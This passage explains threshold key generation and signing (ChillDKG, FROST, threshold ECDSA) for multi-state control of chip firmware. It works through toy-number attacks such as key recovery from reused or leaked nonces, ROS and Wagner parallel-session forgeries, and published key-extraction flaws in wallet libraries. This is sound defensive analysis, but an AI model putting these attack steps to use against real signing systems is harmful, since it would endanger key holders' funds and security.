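Software developers have often had to solve this problem on their own. Nick, Bickers and Ruffing report in *The Key to FROST* that the existing FROST libraries left agreement to the user, and that papers often don't tell engineers which of the many kinds of agreement a DKG needs. In their 2025 talk *No More Guesswork*, Nick and Ruffing said that FROST had many implementations but very few deployments, and that no specification of its key generation existed before theirs. The FROST standard leaves out DKG, as does *FROST Signing Protocol for BIP340 Signatures* (siv2r, 2026),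 a proposal for Bitcoin.

ChillDKG adds encryption and an agreement step to a variant of PedPop. The participants send their messages through a coordinator, which can make the session fail but can't learn the key. At the end, each participant signs the transcript and accepts the new key only after collecting valid signatures from all n participants, which together form a success certificate. If participant A has the certificate and participant B doesn't, perhaps because the network failed, A can show it to B later and B will accept the key too.

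Small errors in this step can be serious. In December 2024, *BIP Draft* (Ruffing, 2024) announced a fix for a vulnerability in ChillDKG, where the signature in the agreement step had not covered the whole message.

Ruffing and Nick advise getting confirmation from every participant before using a joint key. A Bitcoin user who skips this step can still stop sending money to the key, but a factory can't remove a key it has fused into a million chips. The manufacturer should therefore wait for signed confirmations from all the states. Their representatives could also meet and compare transcripts in person, a method Ruffing and Nick suggest for organizations in different places.

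ChillDKG's participants need authentic copies of one another's long-term public keys, because otherwise an impostor could take someone's place. They can check this at any time before the session is final. States that had exchanged those keys could instead put the five public keys in the chip, have it check separate signatures, and skip the DKG.

### Time and bandwidth

The calculations take little computing power for a handful of states. To create a 3-of-5 key with ChillDKG, each participant sends about 400 bytes in total, consisting of three commitments, a proof of possession, a public value for encryption, the encrypted shares and a signature on the transcript. Checking identities and the software would take far longer than running the protocol.

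Large networks need more elaborate protocols. A synchronous DKG relies on deadlines to decide that a silent party has failed, so an attacker who delays messages can make an honest party look absent. Asynchronous DKG works without deadlines, but standard versions tolerate fewer faults. Less than a third of the parties can be faulty, which means only one in a group of five states.

Recent versions are fast. *Practical Constant-Time Asynchronous Distributed Key Generation With Improved Efficiency* (2025) reports that, in tests on up to 202 Amazon cloud machines, the previous leading protocol took about 1.6 to 4.8 times as long as the new one. Kate, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Distributed Key Generation for Blockchains*, use a blockchain for agreement, so their protocol can tolerate faults in up to half the parties. With 256 machines and no disruption, it finished in about 6.5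 seconds. States that sign an update every few months don't need this speed, but they might value a protocol that doesn't treat a slow connection as a refusal.

Zama, a company that builds tools for computing on encrypted data, ran a much heavier DKG among 13 organizations in November 2025. It took about 55 hours, and each party sent 10.5 terabytes. It needed this much time and data mostly because the key, which supports computation on encrypted data, is far more complex than a signing key. The protocol could have finished with four parties offline or malicious, but all 13 completed it without a fault.

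### A state that quits midway

Suppose five states are creating a 3-of-5 key with ChillDKG, and one of them, D, stops responding after sending its shares. Nobody can complete the success certificate without D's signature, so the session fails. The other four can start again without D, but if they want D to have a share of the eventual key, they have to wait for it.

Ruffing and Nick chose this behavior because automatic exclusion would let a faulty coordinator remove participants at will and would weaken the arrangement from the start, from k-of-n to (k − 1)-of-(n − 1). They also argue that a system mainly needs to keep producing signatures, since it rarely creates keys. This is a reasonable choice for a treaty's first key, when no chips depend on it yet and a state that quits has no more leverage than one that refuses to sign the treaty. A state that quits has more leverage if the states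 need a replacement key while existing chips are waiting for an update.

D could also quit after collecting everyone else's signatures on the transcript and withholding its own. D would then have a complete certificate while the others thought the session had failed. If D produced the certificate months later, the others would have to accept that the old session had succeeded, even if they had since created a new key. Chips would be unaffected as long as the factory had burned in only a key that all five had confirmed.

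Even after one participant identifies who caused a failure, governments may still disagree about who was at fault. A participant that aborts ChillDKG can blame someone, but honest participants may blame different parties, and outsiders generally can't verify an accusation. C could send A a bad share and then claim that A was lying. The public complaints in Pedersen's protocol provide better evidence, because everyone can check the disputed share once the sender publishes it.

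If each state signed separately, D's departure would delay only D's key. The other states could generate their own keys independently and decide whether to leave a place for D in the list.

### A supplier that knows the secrets

A state's security module might contain a random number generator whose output its supplier can predict. The numbers would still pass statistical tests, so the state would be unlikely to notice. Suppose A and B buy such modules from one company, while C builds its own. The company can predict A's and B's lines, 2 + x and 4 + 5x, so it knows that the joint key is 6 plus C's number. If that were all it knew, C's randomness would protect the key, because any total would still be possible.

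However, a module usually generates its owner's decryption key too, and ChillDKG derives both the line and the decryption key from one long-term secret. The company could therefore decrypt the shares that C sent to A and B, 9 and 6, and use them to recover C's number, 1. Adding the other participants' numbers, which total 6, gives the joint key, 7. The company could do this years later from ChillDKG's recovery data, which the protocol lets participants store with an untrusted provider because the shares in it are encrypted.

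If only A had used the company's module, the company would have one share, too few to sign under a 2-of-3 rule. The key is safe as long as fewer than k states depend on any one supplier. A 3-of-5 key held in modules from two manufacturers does not meet this condition, because at least three of the five modules must come from the same manufacturer.

States can reduce the risk by combining random numbers from several independent sources, since one good source is enough to make the result unpredictable. A compromised module could still fail to use the numbers it receives. To detect this, a state could run ChillDKG's calculations on two makes of machine and compare the outputs, which should match because the calculations are deterministic once the secret and the fresh randomness are fixed. But either machine could then leak the secret, so both should stay disconnected from any network.

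In Zama's ceremony, by contrast, all 13 parties ran the same approved software inside Amazon's secure enclaves, and their machines could connect only to others running it. This protected the parties from one another's administrators, but it made Amazon a common supplier, and Zama acknowledges that Amazon could help operators break the system's security. Rival states would probably insist on their own hardware and would then have no common manufacturer to vouch for the software on each other's machines.

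A list of separate signatures has the same weakness if k states buy compromised modules, because the supplier could sign as each of them. But each state can choose its own hardware, software and way of generating a key, and these don't have to be compatible with any other state's. The signatures on a forged update would also show whose keys the supplier had used.

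## Two-round signing with FROST and the parallel-session forgery it prevents

States that hold shares of a key need a protocol for signing with those shares. FROST, the scheme that ChillDKG creates keys for, produces Schnorr signatures. It is easiest to follow after seeing how a single signer with the whole key makes one.

### A signature by one signer

To sign a message with the toy private key 7, the signer takes three steps.

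1. Pick a random nonce, say 4, and compute its public value, R = 2^4 = 16.
2. Hash R, the public key and the message to get the challenge, c.
3. Compute z = nonce + c × private key.

The signature consists of R and z. A chip hashes the same three inputs to get c, then tests whether

2^z = R × (public key)^c.

A real challenge is a number of about 256 bits, but this toy example uses c = 5. Then z = 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6 when divided by 11. On the left side, 2^6 = 64 leaves 18 when divided by 23. On the right, 13^5 leaves 4, and 16 × 4 = 64 also leaves 18. The sides match because each is the public value of 4 + 5 × 7.

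A forger who picks z and c first can calculate an R that satisfies the equation, but the chip derives c by hashing R, and the result would almost certainly differ from the forger's c. A forger who picks R first knows c, but then has to work out z from its public value, which is the calculation nobody can do in a group of realistic size.

### Two rounds, two nonces

FROST splits both the key and the nonce among the holders. Each holder uses a hiding nonce and a binding nonce. Komlo and Goldberg introduced the scheme in *FROST* (2020), and Connolly and colleagues published the specification as RFC 9591 in June 2024.

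In round one, every participating holder picks its pair at random and sends the two public values, its commitments, to the coordinator. In round two, the coordinator sends each holder the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder checks that its own commitments are on the list and that it is willing to sign the message. It then makes four calculations.

1. It computes a binding factor for each participant by hashing the joint public key, the message, the whole list of commitments and that participant's number.
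2. It raises each binding commitment to its owner's binding factor and multiplies the results together with all the hiding commitments. This gives R.
3. It hashes R, the joint public key and the message to get the challenge, exactly as a single signer would.
4. It computes its signature share: hiding nonce + binding factor × binding nonce + weight × key share × challenge.

The coordinator adds the signature shares to get z. Suppose holders 1 and 3 sign with the toy key. The binding factors 3 and 6 and the challenge 5 again stand in for hash outputs.

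| | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key share | 10 | 5 |
| Weight | 7 | 5 |
| Hiding and binding nonces | 2, 4 | 6, 1 |
| Commitments | 4, 16 | 18, 2 |
| Binding factor | 3 | 6 |
| Combined nonce | 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 → 3 | 6 + 6 × 1 = 12 → 1 |
| Public value of combined nonce | 8 | 2 |
| Signature share | 3 + 7 × 10 × 5 = 353 → 1 | 1 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 126 → 5 |

R is 8 × 2 = 16, and z is 1 + 5 = 6. This is the same signature the single signer made with nonce 4, because the combined nonces, 3 and 1, add up to 4. The chip runs the same check and gets 18 on both sides.

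The coordinator handles only public information. A dishonest coordinator can spoil a session but can't forge a signature, even if it colludes with k − 1 holders. The messages don't need to be secret, so states could send them over any channel that authenticates the sender. They could also do without a coordinator if each signer sent its messages to all the others, though one missing or invalid share would still spoil the session.

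RFC 9591 covers five combinations of group and hash function. Two of them produce signatures that ordinary Ed25519 and Ed448 verifiers accept, so a chip that already checks either signature type needs no new code. The P-256 version is less convenient because many devices use that curve with a different algorithm, ECDSA, and their verification code would reject a Schnorr signature.

Despite its RFC number, the document is informational, and Connolly and colleagues write that it "is not a standard". It comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, not from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets Internet standards. It includes test vectors, which are worked examples with every intermediate value. Engineers in different countries could use them to check that their independently written programs agree.

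### Keeping nonces secret and using them once

A signer who uses a nonce twice reveals the key to anyone who has both signatures. Suppose the single signer uses the nonce 4 again and the new challenge is 8. The new z is 4 + 8 × 7 = 60 → 5. Subtracting one z from the other cancels the nonce. The z values differ by 5 − 6 = −1 → 10 and the challenges differ by 3, so the key is 10/3. Dividing by 3 on the eleven-hour clock means multiplying by 4, so the key is 10 × 4 = 40 → 7.

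In FROST, a signature share depends on three values the coordinator doesn't know: the holder's two nonces and its key share. If a holder uses the same two nonces in three sessions, the coordinator gets three equations, which are normally enough to solve for the key share.

Ed25519 protects single signers by deriving the nonce from the key and the message, so a new message always gets a new nonce. FROST can't use this method because a dishonest participant could ask for another session on the same message and change only its own commitments. An honest holder that derived its nonces this way would repeat them, but the binding factors and the challenge would be new. After three such sessions, the dishonest participant could calculate the honest holder's key share.

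FROST's nonces therefore have to be random. Connolly and colleagues generate each one by hashing 32 fresh random bytes together with the key share, so someone who can predict the bytes still can't predict the nonce without knowing the share. They put the chance of a repeat at no more than 2^−128 for a holder that makes up to 2^64 signatures. That bound holds only if the random number generator works. If a device's generator starts from the same stored state at every boot and produces the same bytes, the device will also repeat its nonces.

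A leaked nonce is as dangerous as a repeated one. Holder 1's combined nonce was 3 and its signature share was 1. Someone who learned the nonce could subtract it from the signature share to get −2 → 9, then divide by the weight times the challenge, 7 × 5 = 35 → 2. Dividing by 2 here is the same as multiplying by 6, so the result is 9 × 6 = 54 → 10, which is holder 1's key share.

These rules are awkward for a state that keeps its share on an offline device in a vault. The device has to store its nonces between the rounds, possibly for days, and then erase them permanently. If officials restore the device from a backup made between the rounds, they also restore nonces it has already used, so backups should contain the key share but never the nonces.

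In Komlo and Goldberg's protocol, a holder deletes its nonces before it sends its signature share. If the power fails between these steps, the group loses the session and starts again with new nonces. If the holder sent its share first, a power failure could leave the used nonces on its device.

Connolly and colleagues suggest that the coordinator could keep a record of commitments, because a repeated nonce produces a repeated commitment. But a coordinator working for a rival state might exploit a repeat instead of reporting it, so each state should keep its own log of commitments outside the device and check it for repeats before round two.

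Each FROST signature takes two trips to the vault, one per round. A state that adds its own signature to a list needs only one trip, and with Ed25519 its device stores only the key between signatures and doesn't need fresh randomness. Komlo and Goldberg save a trip by having each holder create many nonce pairs at once and publish all the commitments in advance. With 20 pairs, a state could sign quarterly updates for five years with one trip each. However, it would have to guard 40 secret numbers for years and never use a pair twice. RFC 9591 leaves out this single-round version, and for four signatures a year the extra trip seems worth making.

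### Forging a signature without binding factors

A simpler protocol would give each holder one nonce and omit the binding factors. Its signatures would pass the same check on the chip, but a dishonest participant could forge signatures by opening several sessions at once.

Suppose states A and C hold shares 1 and 3 of the toy key. A's weight times its share is 7 × 10 = 70 → 4, and C's is 5 × 5 = 25 → 3. C proposes two harmless updates and opens a session for each. A picks the nonces 2 and 6 and sends the commitments 4 and 18. C doesn't send its own commitments yet.

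C first prepares the forgery. It multiplies A's commitments, 4 × 18 = 72 → 3, and takes 3 as the R of a signature on a ruleset that A has never seen. Suppose the hash gives this forgery a challenge of 10. C now needs the challenges of the two open sessions to add up to 10. It can try one commitment of its own after another, because each changes the session's R and therefore its challenge. C eventually finds commitments that give the challenges 3 and 7, and sends them. A replies with

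2 + 3 × 4 = 14 → 3 and 6 + 7 × 4 = 34 → 1.

The replies add up to 4. C adds its own part for the forged ruleset, 10 × 3 = 30 → 8, and gets z = 12 → 1. On the chip, the left side of the check is 2^1 = 2. On the right side, 13^10 leaves 16, and 3 × 16 = 48 leaves 2, so the chip accepts the signature. C now has valid joint signatures on three updates, although A approved only two.

One dishonest signer can do this in a group of any size. In a 5-of-5 group, where every state is supposed to have a veto, any one state could sign alone. C, for example, could add up the other four states' replies and treat the sum as a single reply.

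In the toy group, C needs about eleven tries. In a real group, C must hit one exact number out of about 2^256, and two sessions are too few to make this practical. With more sessions, C has more numbers to combine, and an algorithm by David Wagner finds suitable sums by merging lists of candidates in stages. The algorithm takes roughly 2^87 steps with three sessions, 2^55 with 15 and 2^39 with 127. A thousand machines, each doing a billion steps a second, would finish 2^55 steps in about ten hours.

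In 2019, Manu Drijvers and colleagues used Wagner's algorithm to attack multisignature schemes that preceded MuSig2. Nick and colleagues write that this work showed that every two-round scheme proposed until then, except those using pairings, is insecure when sessions run in parallel. Komlo and Goldberg point out that the attack works equally well against threshold signatures.

C can also vary the message instead of its own commitment. *Insecure Shortcuts in MuSig*, a post by the Bitcoin technology company Blockstream, explains a forgery of this kind with four sessions. In that example, the signers exchange nonce commitments before settling on the messages. Adding a round in which every signer fixes its commitment in advance therefore doesn't prevent the forgery if the attacker can still choose what the group signs.

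### The ROS problem

The search for matching challenges is a case of the ROS problem, which Claus-Peter Schnorr described in 2001. The name stands for "random inhomogeneities in an overdetermined solvable system of linear equations". A solver must find ℓ + 1 different equations in ℓ unknowns that all hold at the same time. For each equation, the solver chooses the coefficients on the left side and a string, and the right side is a hash of both. Values for ℓ unknowns can normally satisfy only ℓ such equations.

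In C's forgery, the unknowns are the challenges of the two open sessions. Each challenge must equal the hash for its own session, which gives two equations. Their sum must equal the hash for the forged ruleset, which gives a third equation, corresponding to the extra signature.

For two decades the best known method was Wagner's, which is faster than brute force but still slow unless the attacker opens many sessions. In 2021, Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, in *On the (in)security of ROS*, replaced the search with binary arithmetic. Suppose C opens four sessions with A and prepares two possible commitments of its own for each. It then has a choice of two challenges in every session:

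3 or 4, 5 or 7, 1 or 5, 2 or 10.

The lower numbers add up to 11, which is 0 on the clock. Switching to the higher number adds 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on the session, so C can reach every total from 0 to 15. C multiplies A's four commitments to get the forgery's R, then hashes R with the forged ruleset to get the challenge. If the challenge is 10, C writes it as 2 + 8 and uses 7 instead of 5 and 10 instead of 2. The four sessions' challenges are then 3, 7, 1 and 10, which add up to 21, or 10 on the clock.

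In practice the two challenges in a session would differ by a random amount. C corrects for this by multiplying each session's contribution by a constant. Four sessions are enough in the toy group because four binary digits can represent every number below 11. A 256-bit group takes 256 sessions, and then the attacker needs almost no computation.

Benhamouda and colleagues broke blind Schnorr signatures on 256-bit curves this way in a few seconds. In a blind signature, the signer approves a message without seeing it. They also combined their method with Wagner's so that the attack needs fewer sessions. With 197 sessions, the combined attack takes about 2^20 steps, compared with 2^39 for Wagner's alone. With 128 sessions, it takes about 2^32. They considered an attack possible with as few as nine sessions.

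Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) reduced the number of sessions the fast attack needs by using number bases higher than two. Their method takes about 0.725 sessions per bit, or 186 for a 256-bit group. In their test, it broke blind Schnorr signatures in a few seconds with 192 sessions open.

### The schemes that fell and the repair

The 2021 attack broke multisignature schemes including CoSi and the original two-round version of MuSig, the predecessor of MuSig2. It also broke partially blind signatures and some anonymous credentials. Many of the original papers had claimed security only for sessions run one after another, or for a small number in parallel, so the attack didn't contradict their proofs. But nobody could safely use these schemes on a server that runs many sessions at once.

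The attack broke the threshold scheme by Gennaro and colleagues, in which the signers run Pedersen's DKG to create each nonce. Their proof covered only one session at a time. In Pedersen's DKG, the last party to publish has the advantage that C needs. The attack fails if the signers use the repaired DKG instead.

*FROST* (2020), the January 2020 version, claimed to prove that the scheme was as secure as single-party Schnorr signatures, but that version was vulnerable to the same parallel attack. Komlo and Goldberg changed the signing procedure on 19 July 2020, and the published scheme and RFC 9591 both use the new one.

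The repair makes an honest holder's nonce depend on everything the attacker might change. In the two-nonce example, holder 1's binding factor was 3, its combined nonce was 3 and its public value was 8. If holder 3 tries a different commitment and this changes holder 1's binding factor to 5, holder 1's combined nonce becomes 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 → 0, and its public value becomes 1.

C's forgery depended on multiplying A's commitments first and adjusting the challenges afterwards. With binding factors, every adjustment also changes the values C multiplied, so the forgery gets a new R and a new challenge. To keep A's contribution fixed, C would have to find two different commitment lists that give A the same binding factor, which would be a collision in the hash function.

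This protection requires each holder to generate one extra nonce and compute a few hashes. But nobody can tell from a finished signature whether the signers used it. If all the states ran the same library and it left out the binding factors, its signatures would still pass every check on the chip. To detect the omission, states would have to inspect the code or compare its output with the test vectors.

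### What the proofs cover

A security proof for a signature scheme shows that anyone who can forge signatures could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Komlo and Goldberg proved this for a more interactive variant of FROST and argued that the result also applies to FROST itself. Connolly and colleagues also rely on a 2022 analysis by Bellare, Crites and colleagues, which distinguishes several levels of security for threshold signatures. At the lowest level, a forgery counts only if no honest holder has contributed to a signature on that message. Higher levels also rule out completing a signature when some honest holders have contributed but too few to reach k.

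That distinction matters to states because one might sign a proposal early while others are still deciding. It also affects the choice of FROST variant. RFC 9591 recommends against a faster version that uses one binding factor for the whole group, which no longer guarantees that the holders who started a session are the ones who finished it.

FROST's security proof models the hash function as truly random. It also assumes that the "one-more" version of finding a private number from its public value is hard, which is a stronger assumption than assuming the ordinary problem is hard. In the "one-more" version, the attacker can request the private numbers for a limited number of public values, and must find one more private number than it was given.

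The proofs from 2020 and 2022 apply to an attacker who decides which holders to corrupt before the protocol starts. An intelligence service would more likely watch the signing sessions for years and then choose whose device to break into. Cryptographers call a scheme adaptively secure if it withstands such an attacker, and NIST has said it strongly prefers schemes with a proof of adaptive security.

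Crites and Stewart (2025), in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, showed why FROST's proof is hard to extend. Their attack starts from the public values of the holders' shares, which are 12, 4 and 9 for the toy key. The attacker multiplies A's and B's values, 12 × 4 = 48 → 2, and uses 2 as the R of a forgery. If the challenge is 5, the z that passes the check is 7 times B's share, because all the shares lie on one line. The attacker breaks into B's device, finds the share 2, and computes z = 7 × 2 = 14 → 3. The check gives 2^3 = 8 on the left and 2 × 4 = 8 on the right.

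The attacker has produced a 2-of-3 signature from one stolen share, without help from the other holders. Unlike the ROS attacks, this attack doesn't need parallel sessions. If the challenge had been 1, the attacker would have needed A's share instead, and if it had been 10, C's. With any of the other eight challenges, the attacker would have had to change the forged file and try again. An attacker who had settled on B in advance could use only one challenge in eleven, so choosing the victim after seeing the challenge triples the chance of success.

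In a real group with about 2^256 possible challenges, three that work are too few to help an attacker. With a 3-of-5 key, the attacker can corrupt two holders, and there are ten possible pairs, so only ten challenges would work. But a network of 1,024 holders with a threshold near 512 has roughly 2^1019 possible sets of holders to corrupt, so a suitable set almost certainly exists for any challenge. It is an open question whether anyone can find that set efficiently. Crites and Stewart call the attack "plausible" for this reason.

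Any full proof for FROST therefore has to assume that this search is hard. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves FROST secure against an attacker who adaptively corrupts up to k − 1 holders. The proof assumes that a closely related search problem, LDVR, is hard and that the attacker builds new group elements only by combining ones it has already seen. For an attacker who corrupts at most (k − 1)/2 holders, the paper needs only the assumptions of the earlier proofs.

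*On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, January 2026) still described the difficulty of both search problems as an open question. The problem behind the plausible attack is equivalent to one in the theory of error-correcting codes. Crites notes that researchers have proved many versions of that problem hard in general, but not quite for the parameters that Schnorr signatures use. For many group sizes and numbers of corrupted holders, however, LDVR is hard without any assumption.

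A handful of states can largely ignore this question. For a 3-of-5 key, security can be proved by guessing in advance which two holders the attacker will corrupt, and the guess is right one time in ten. The attacker's chance of success is then at most ten times what the older proofs allow, which is still negligible if that chance was extremely small to begin with. For a 5-of-5 key the factor is five. Guessing becomes useless only when the number of possible sets of corrupted holders is enormous.

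Larger groups can choose newer variants. *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) each describe a two-round scheme with full adaptive security that doesn't depend on LDVR. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) describes a scheme that adds a round to rely on a weaker assumption. All three schemes produce Schnorr signatures, so a group could adopt one without changing the signature check on its chips, although the holders might first have to set up additional secrets.

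### States that sign four times a year

States that sign one update per quarter and finish each session before starting the next would not be exposed to ROS attacks, even without binding factors. Benhamouda and colleagues suggest running sessions one at a time as the easiest countermeasure for blind signatures. But states could have several sessions open at once without recognizing them as parallel.

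A session is open from when a holder sends its commitments until it deletes the matching nonces. If a quarterly release contains a separate firmware file for each of 16 chip models, officials who have travelled to the vault would naturally collect the commitments for all 16 files on the first trip and sign all the files on the second. Those 16 open sessions are enough for the attack of about 2^55 steps, and the days between the trips would give a dishonest state time to run it. The states could avoid this by signing a single list of the 16 file hashes.

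Failed sessions can accumulate too. A dishonest state could repeatedly blame a bad connection and ask to start again. If the other states' devices kept the nonces from each attempt, the dishonest state could later ask them to finish all the sessions together. Publishing batches of commitments in advance creates the same opportunity. A device could refuse to start a session while another is unfinished, but it couldn't detect sessions on a backup device that holds the same share.

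With FROST, none of this allows a forgery, so states don't have to trust one another's officials to follow a rule about parallel sessions. The one-at-a-time rule is still useful because a device that stores only one nonce pair has fewer secrets to leak or repeat. A separate-signature list avoids the ROS attacks altogether, since each state chooses its own nonce and no other party can influence the challenge it answers.

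## Threshold ECDSA and its record of implementation flaws

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, so chips that check only ECDSA, a more common type, will reject them. To control such chips jointly without changing their boot code, states would have to split an ECDSA private key. New chips could leave the factory with a joint public key, but chips already in data centers carry the manufacturer's public key. The manufacturer could split the matching private key into shares, but the states would then have to trust it as a dealer.

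Cryptographers have designed many threshold ECDSA protocols, mainly because Bitcoin and Ethereum use ECDSA. Companies now use these protocols to protect hundreds of billions of dollars, so both researchers and thieves have studied the code closely.

### Why ECDSA is harder to divide

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer gets r from the public value of a nonce. In the form given by zkSecurity's *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks*, the other number is

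s = (hash + r × private key) / nonce.

With the toy key 7 and the nonce 4, the public value is 16, which gives r = 5 modulo 11. If the message's hash is 1, the numerator is 1 + 5 × 7 = 36, which is 3 modulo 11. Dividing by 4 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 3, so s = 9.

Unlike Schnorr signing, ECDSA divides by the nonce, and the holders can't do this by each inverting their own share. Suppose holders 1 and 3 have shares 3 and 1 of the nonce 4. Modulo 11, the inverses of the shares are 4 and 1, which add up to 5, but the inverse of the nonce is 3. The formula also multiplies the key by the nonce's inverse, and no holder knows either number. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) traces the extra complexity of threshold ECDSA to these two operations.

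A standard trick turns the division into multiplication. The holders create another random number, say 5, which they hold as 3 + 2. They multiply it by the nonce, 4 × 5 = 20 → 9, and publish the 9. Nobody can work out the nonce from it because the random number stays secret, but anyone can calculate its inverse, which is also 5. Holder 1 multiplies its 3 by this inverse and gets 4, holder 3 multiplies its 2 and gets 10, and the results add up to 3, the inverse of the nonce.

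The holders still have to calculate (3 + 1) × (3 + 2) without showing each other their numbers. Holder 1 can calculate 3 × 3 alone, and holder 3 can calculate 1 × 2 alone. The other two products, 3 × 2 and 1 × 3, each use one secret number from each holder.

### Two ways to multiply secrets

One remedy is Paillier encryption, which lets people do arithmetic on numbers they can't read. For the product 3 × 2, holder 1 sends its 3 in encrypted form. Holder 3 multiplies it by 2 and adds a random mask, say 4, without decrypting anything. Holder 1 decrypts the result, 10, and holder 3 keeps −4, which is 7 modulo 11. These add up to 17, which is 6 modulo 11, the correct product, and neither holder has learned the other's number. Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder's GG18 (2018) and GG20 (2020) protocols work this way, as does their successor, CGGMP21.

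The other remedy is oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one without the sender learning which. Holder 3 writes its 2 in binary, as 10. For the ones digit, holder 1 offers a random mask, 5, or the mask plus 3, which is 8. For the twos digit, it offers another mask, 7, or that mask plus 6, which is 13 → 2. Holder 3 takes the plain mask, 5, for its 0 and the second number, 2, for its 1, and adds them to get 7. Holder 1 subtracts both masks from zero and gets −12 → 10. The two results again add up to 17 → 6. The DKLs protocols, named after Doerner, Kondi, Lee and shelat, use this method.

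| Protocol | How holders multiply secrets | Rounds per signature |
|---|---|---|
| GG18, in Binance's library | Paillier encryption | 9 |
| GG20 | Paillier encryption | 7 |
| CGGMP24, a revision of CGGMP21 | Paillier encryption | 3 in advance, 1 with the message |
| DKLs, 2023 version | Oblivious transfer | 3 |
| FROST | Not needed | 2 |

The first count comes from CertiK, a security company. The CGGMP24 count comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66016* (2025), an entry in a public register of software flaws. If the shares are kept on offline devices, nine rounds would require nine trips to the vault.

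Every pair of signers has to multiply secrets. According to THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies that used GG20, each of 12 signers did this with 11 others, making 66 pairs. A 5-of-5 group has ten pairs. Each participant also needs a Paillier key, the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each, and finding the primes can take a few minutes. One encrypted number takes 512 bytes, compared with 32 for a FROST signature share. Using oblivious transfer instead of Paillier encryption requires less computation but usually sends more data. Either method would be practical for states that sign four times a year.

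Paillier's more serious drawback is that it requires extra proofs. Its numbers wrap around at about 2,048 bits, compared with usually 256 in ECDSA, and a participant can exploit the difference by encrypting an oversized number. Participants therefore attach zero-knowledge proofs that their numbers are in range and that they built their keys correctly, and most of the known flaws are in these proofs.

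### Checks missing from the code

In 2020, researchers reported several flaws in threshold-signing libraries, including tss-lib, the open-source library of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes one called Golden Shoe. Participants sent each other parameters for the range proofs, and the code did not check them before using them. A dishonest participant could choose parameters that made the others' proofs reveal their secrets. One signature was enough to learn every share, and that signature was valid, so nothing looked wrong. The fix required each participant to prove that its parameters were sound.

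Another of the 2020 flaws, Forget and Forgive, affected resharing. A holder that received a valid new share overwrote its old one, while a holder that received an invalid share kept the old one. One dishonest participant could therefore leave the group with an unusable mix of old and new shares, without taking part in any signature. The attacker couldn't read the key this way but could lock it and demand a ransom. The developers added a final round of confirmations, but Kudelski Security, which audited a library from the bank ING, found that this could make the problem worse if a dishonest participant sent different confirmations to different holders.

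Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) reported a simpler mistake in tss-lib. In Shamir's scheme, no holder may have the number 0, because that holder's share would be the secret itself. The code rejected 0 but not larger numbers that wrap around to it, as 11 does on the toy clock. A participant could therefore steal the others' secrets during key generation. Trail of Bits listed six affected repositories, most of them copies of Binance's code. The corrected code wraps the number around before comparing it with 0.

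In 2023, three researchers at Fireblocks, a company that safeguards cryptocurrency, disclosed a group of flaws called BitForge. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, demonstrated two of them on their own accounts at the wallet companies ZenGo and BitGo. BitGo's self-written protocol had no zero-knowledge proofs, and a dishonest participant could extract the key in the first signing session. BitGo soon withdrew the protocol.

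ZenGo used Lindell17, a two-party protocol that requires the parties to stop signing permanently after one invalid signature. The Fireblocks team found no implementation that did this. Each failure revealed a little about the other party's key share, and 256 signatures revealed all of it. The flaw affected five vendors or libraries. The team recommended an additional proof instead of a strict stop, because a strict stop would let anyone who altered one bit of a message lock a wallet permanently. Under a treaty, it would let any state permanently disable the joint key.

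Verichains, another security company, disclosed TSSHOCK in the same month. Its three attacks defeated the proof that developers had added after Golden Shoe. In this proof, the prover answers a series of yes-or-no challenges, and a cheating prover has a one-in-two chance of guessing each one. The original code used 128 challenges, but Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, cut this to one to save time. Other libraries used a single large challenge, which is safe in some mathematical groups but not in this one. In tss-lib, the code joined values with dollar signs before hashing them, so the pairs "a$", "b" and "a", "$b" gave the same hash, which let a cheating prover rearrange its answers.

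One dishonest participant could extract the key with one or two signatures, leaving no trace. Verichains listed nine affected projects. Most fixed their code, but ING's library was still vulnerable when Verichains published its findings, and ZenGo had stopped maintaining its library. Auditors had reported the dollar-sign problem to Binance in 2019 but rated it low severity, and the first fix was incomplete.

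Implementations based on oblivious transfer have also had flaws. Trail of Bits' *Don't overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) describes a client's software in which a malicious participant could make chosen sessions fail and learn secret bits from the pattern of failures. Repeating the attack exposed the key. The remedy was to punish or exclude any participant that caused such failures.

### Checks missing from the papers

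Programmers who follow a paper exactly can still produce insecure code. Gennaro and Goldfeder had suggested omitting one computationally intensive proof because they conjectured that this would reveal too little to matter. In December 2021, Dmytro Tymokhanov and Omer Shlomovits disproved the conjecture with an attack they called Alpha-Rays. Ledger's *Alpha-Rays* (2021) explains that the two researchers also found a faster attack on code that omitted a check from the fully proven version. Either attack let one signer extract all the other shares after a few attempted signatures. Ledger sells hardware wallets, a competing product, but its advice to create new keys was sound, since nobody could tell whether an attacker already had the old ones.

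The most widespread BitForge flaw was also in the GG18 and GG20 papers, which didn't require participants to prove that their Paillier keys were products of exactly two large primes. A dishonest participant with a malformed key could extract the joint key after 16 signatures, all of which could look normal. The flaw affected more than ten vendors or libraries, and the fix was to add the missing proof. In a talk, Makriyannis and Yomtov (2023) described most of the BitForge attacks as "not implementation specific".

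The figure of 16 applies to the protocols as their designers revised them in 2021 to close a small theoretical leak. The revision made this attack, which is more serious than the leak, much easier. Most libraries had ignored the revision, and attacking them took about a million signatures for each other participant.

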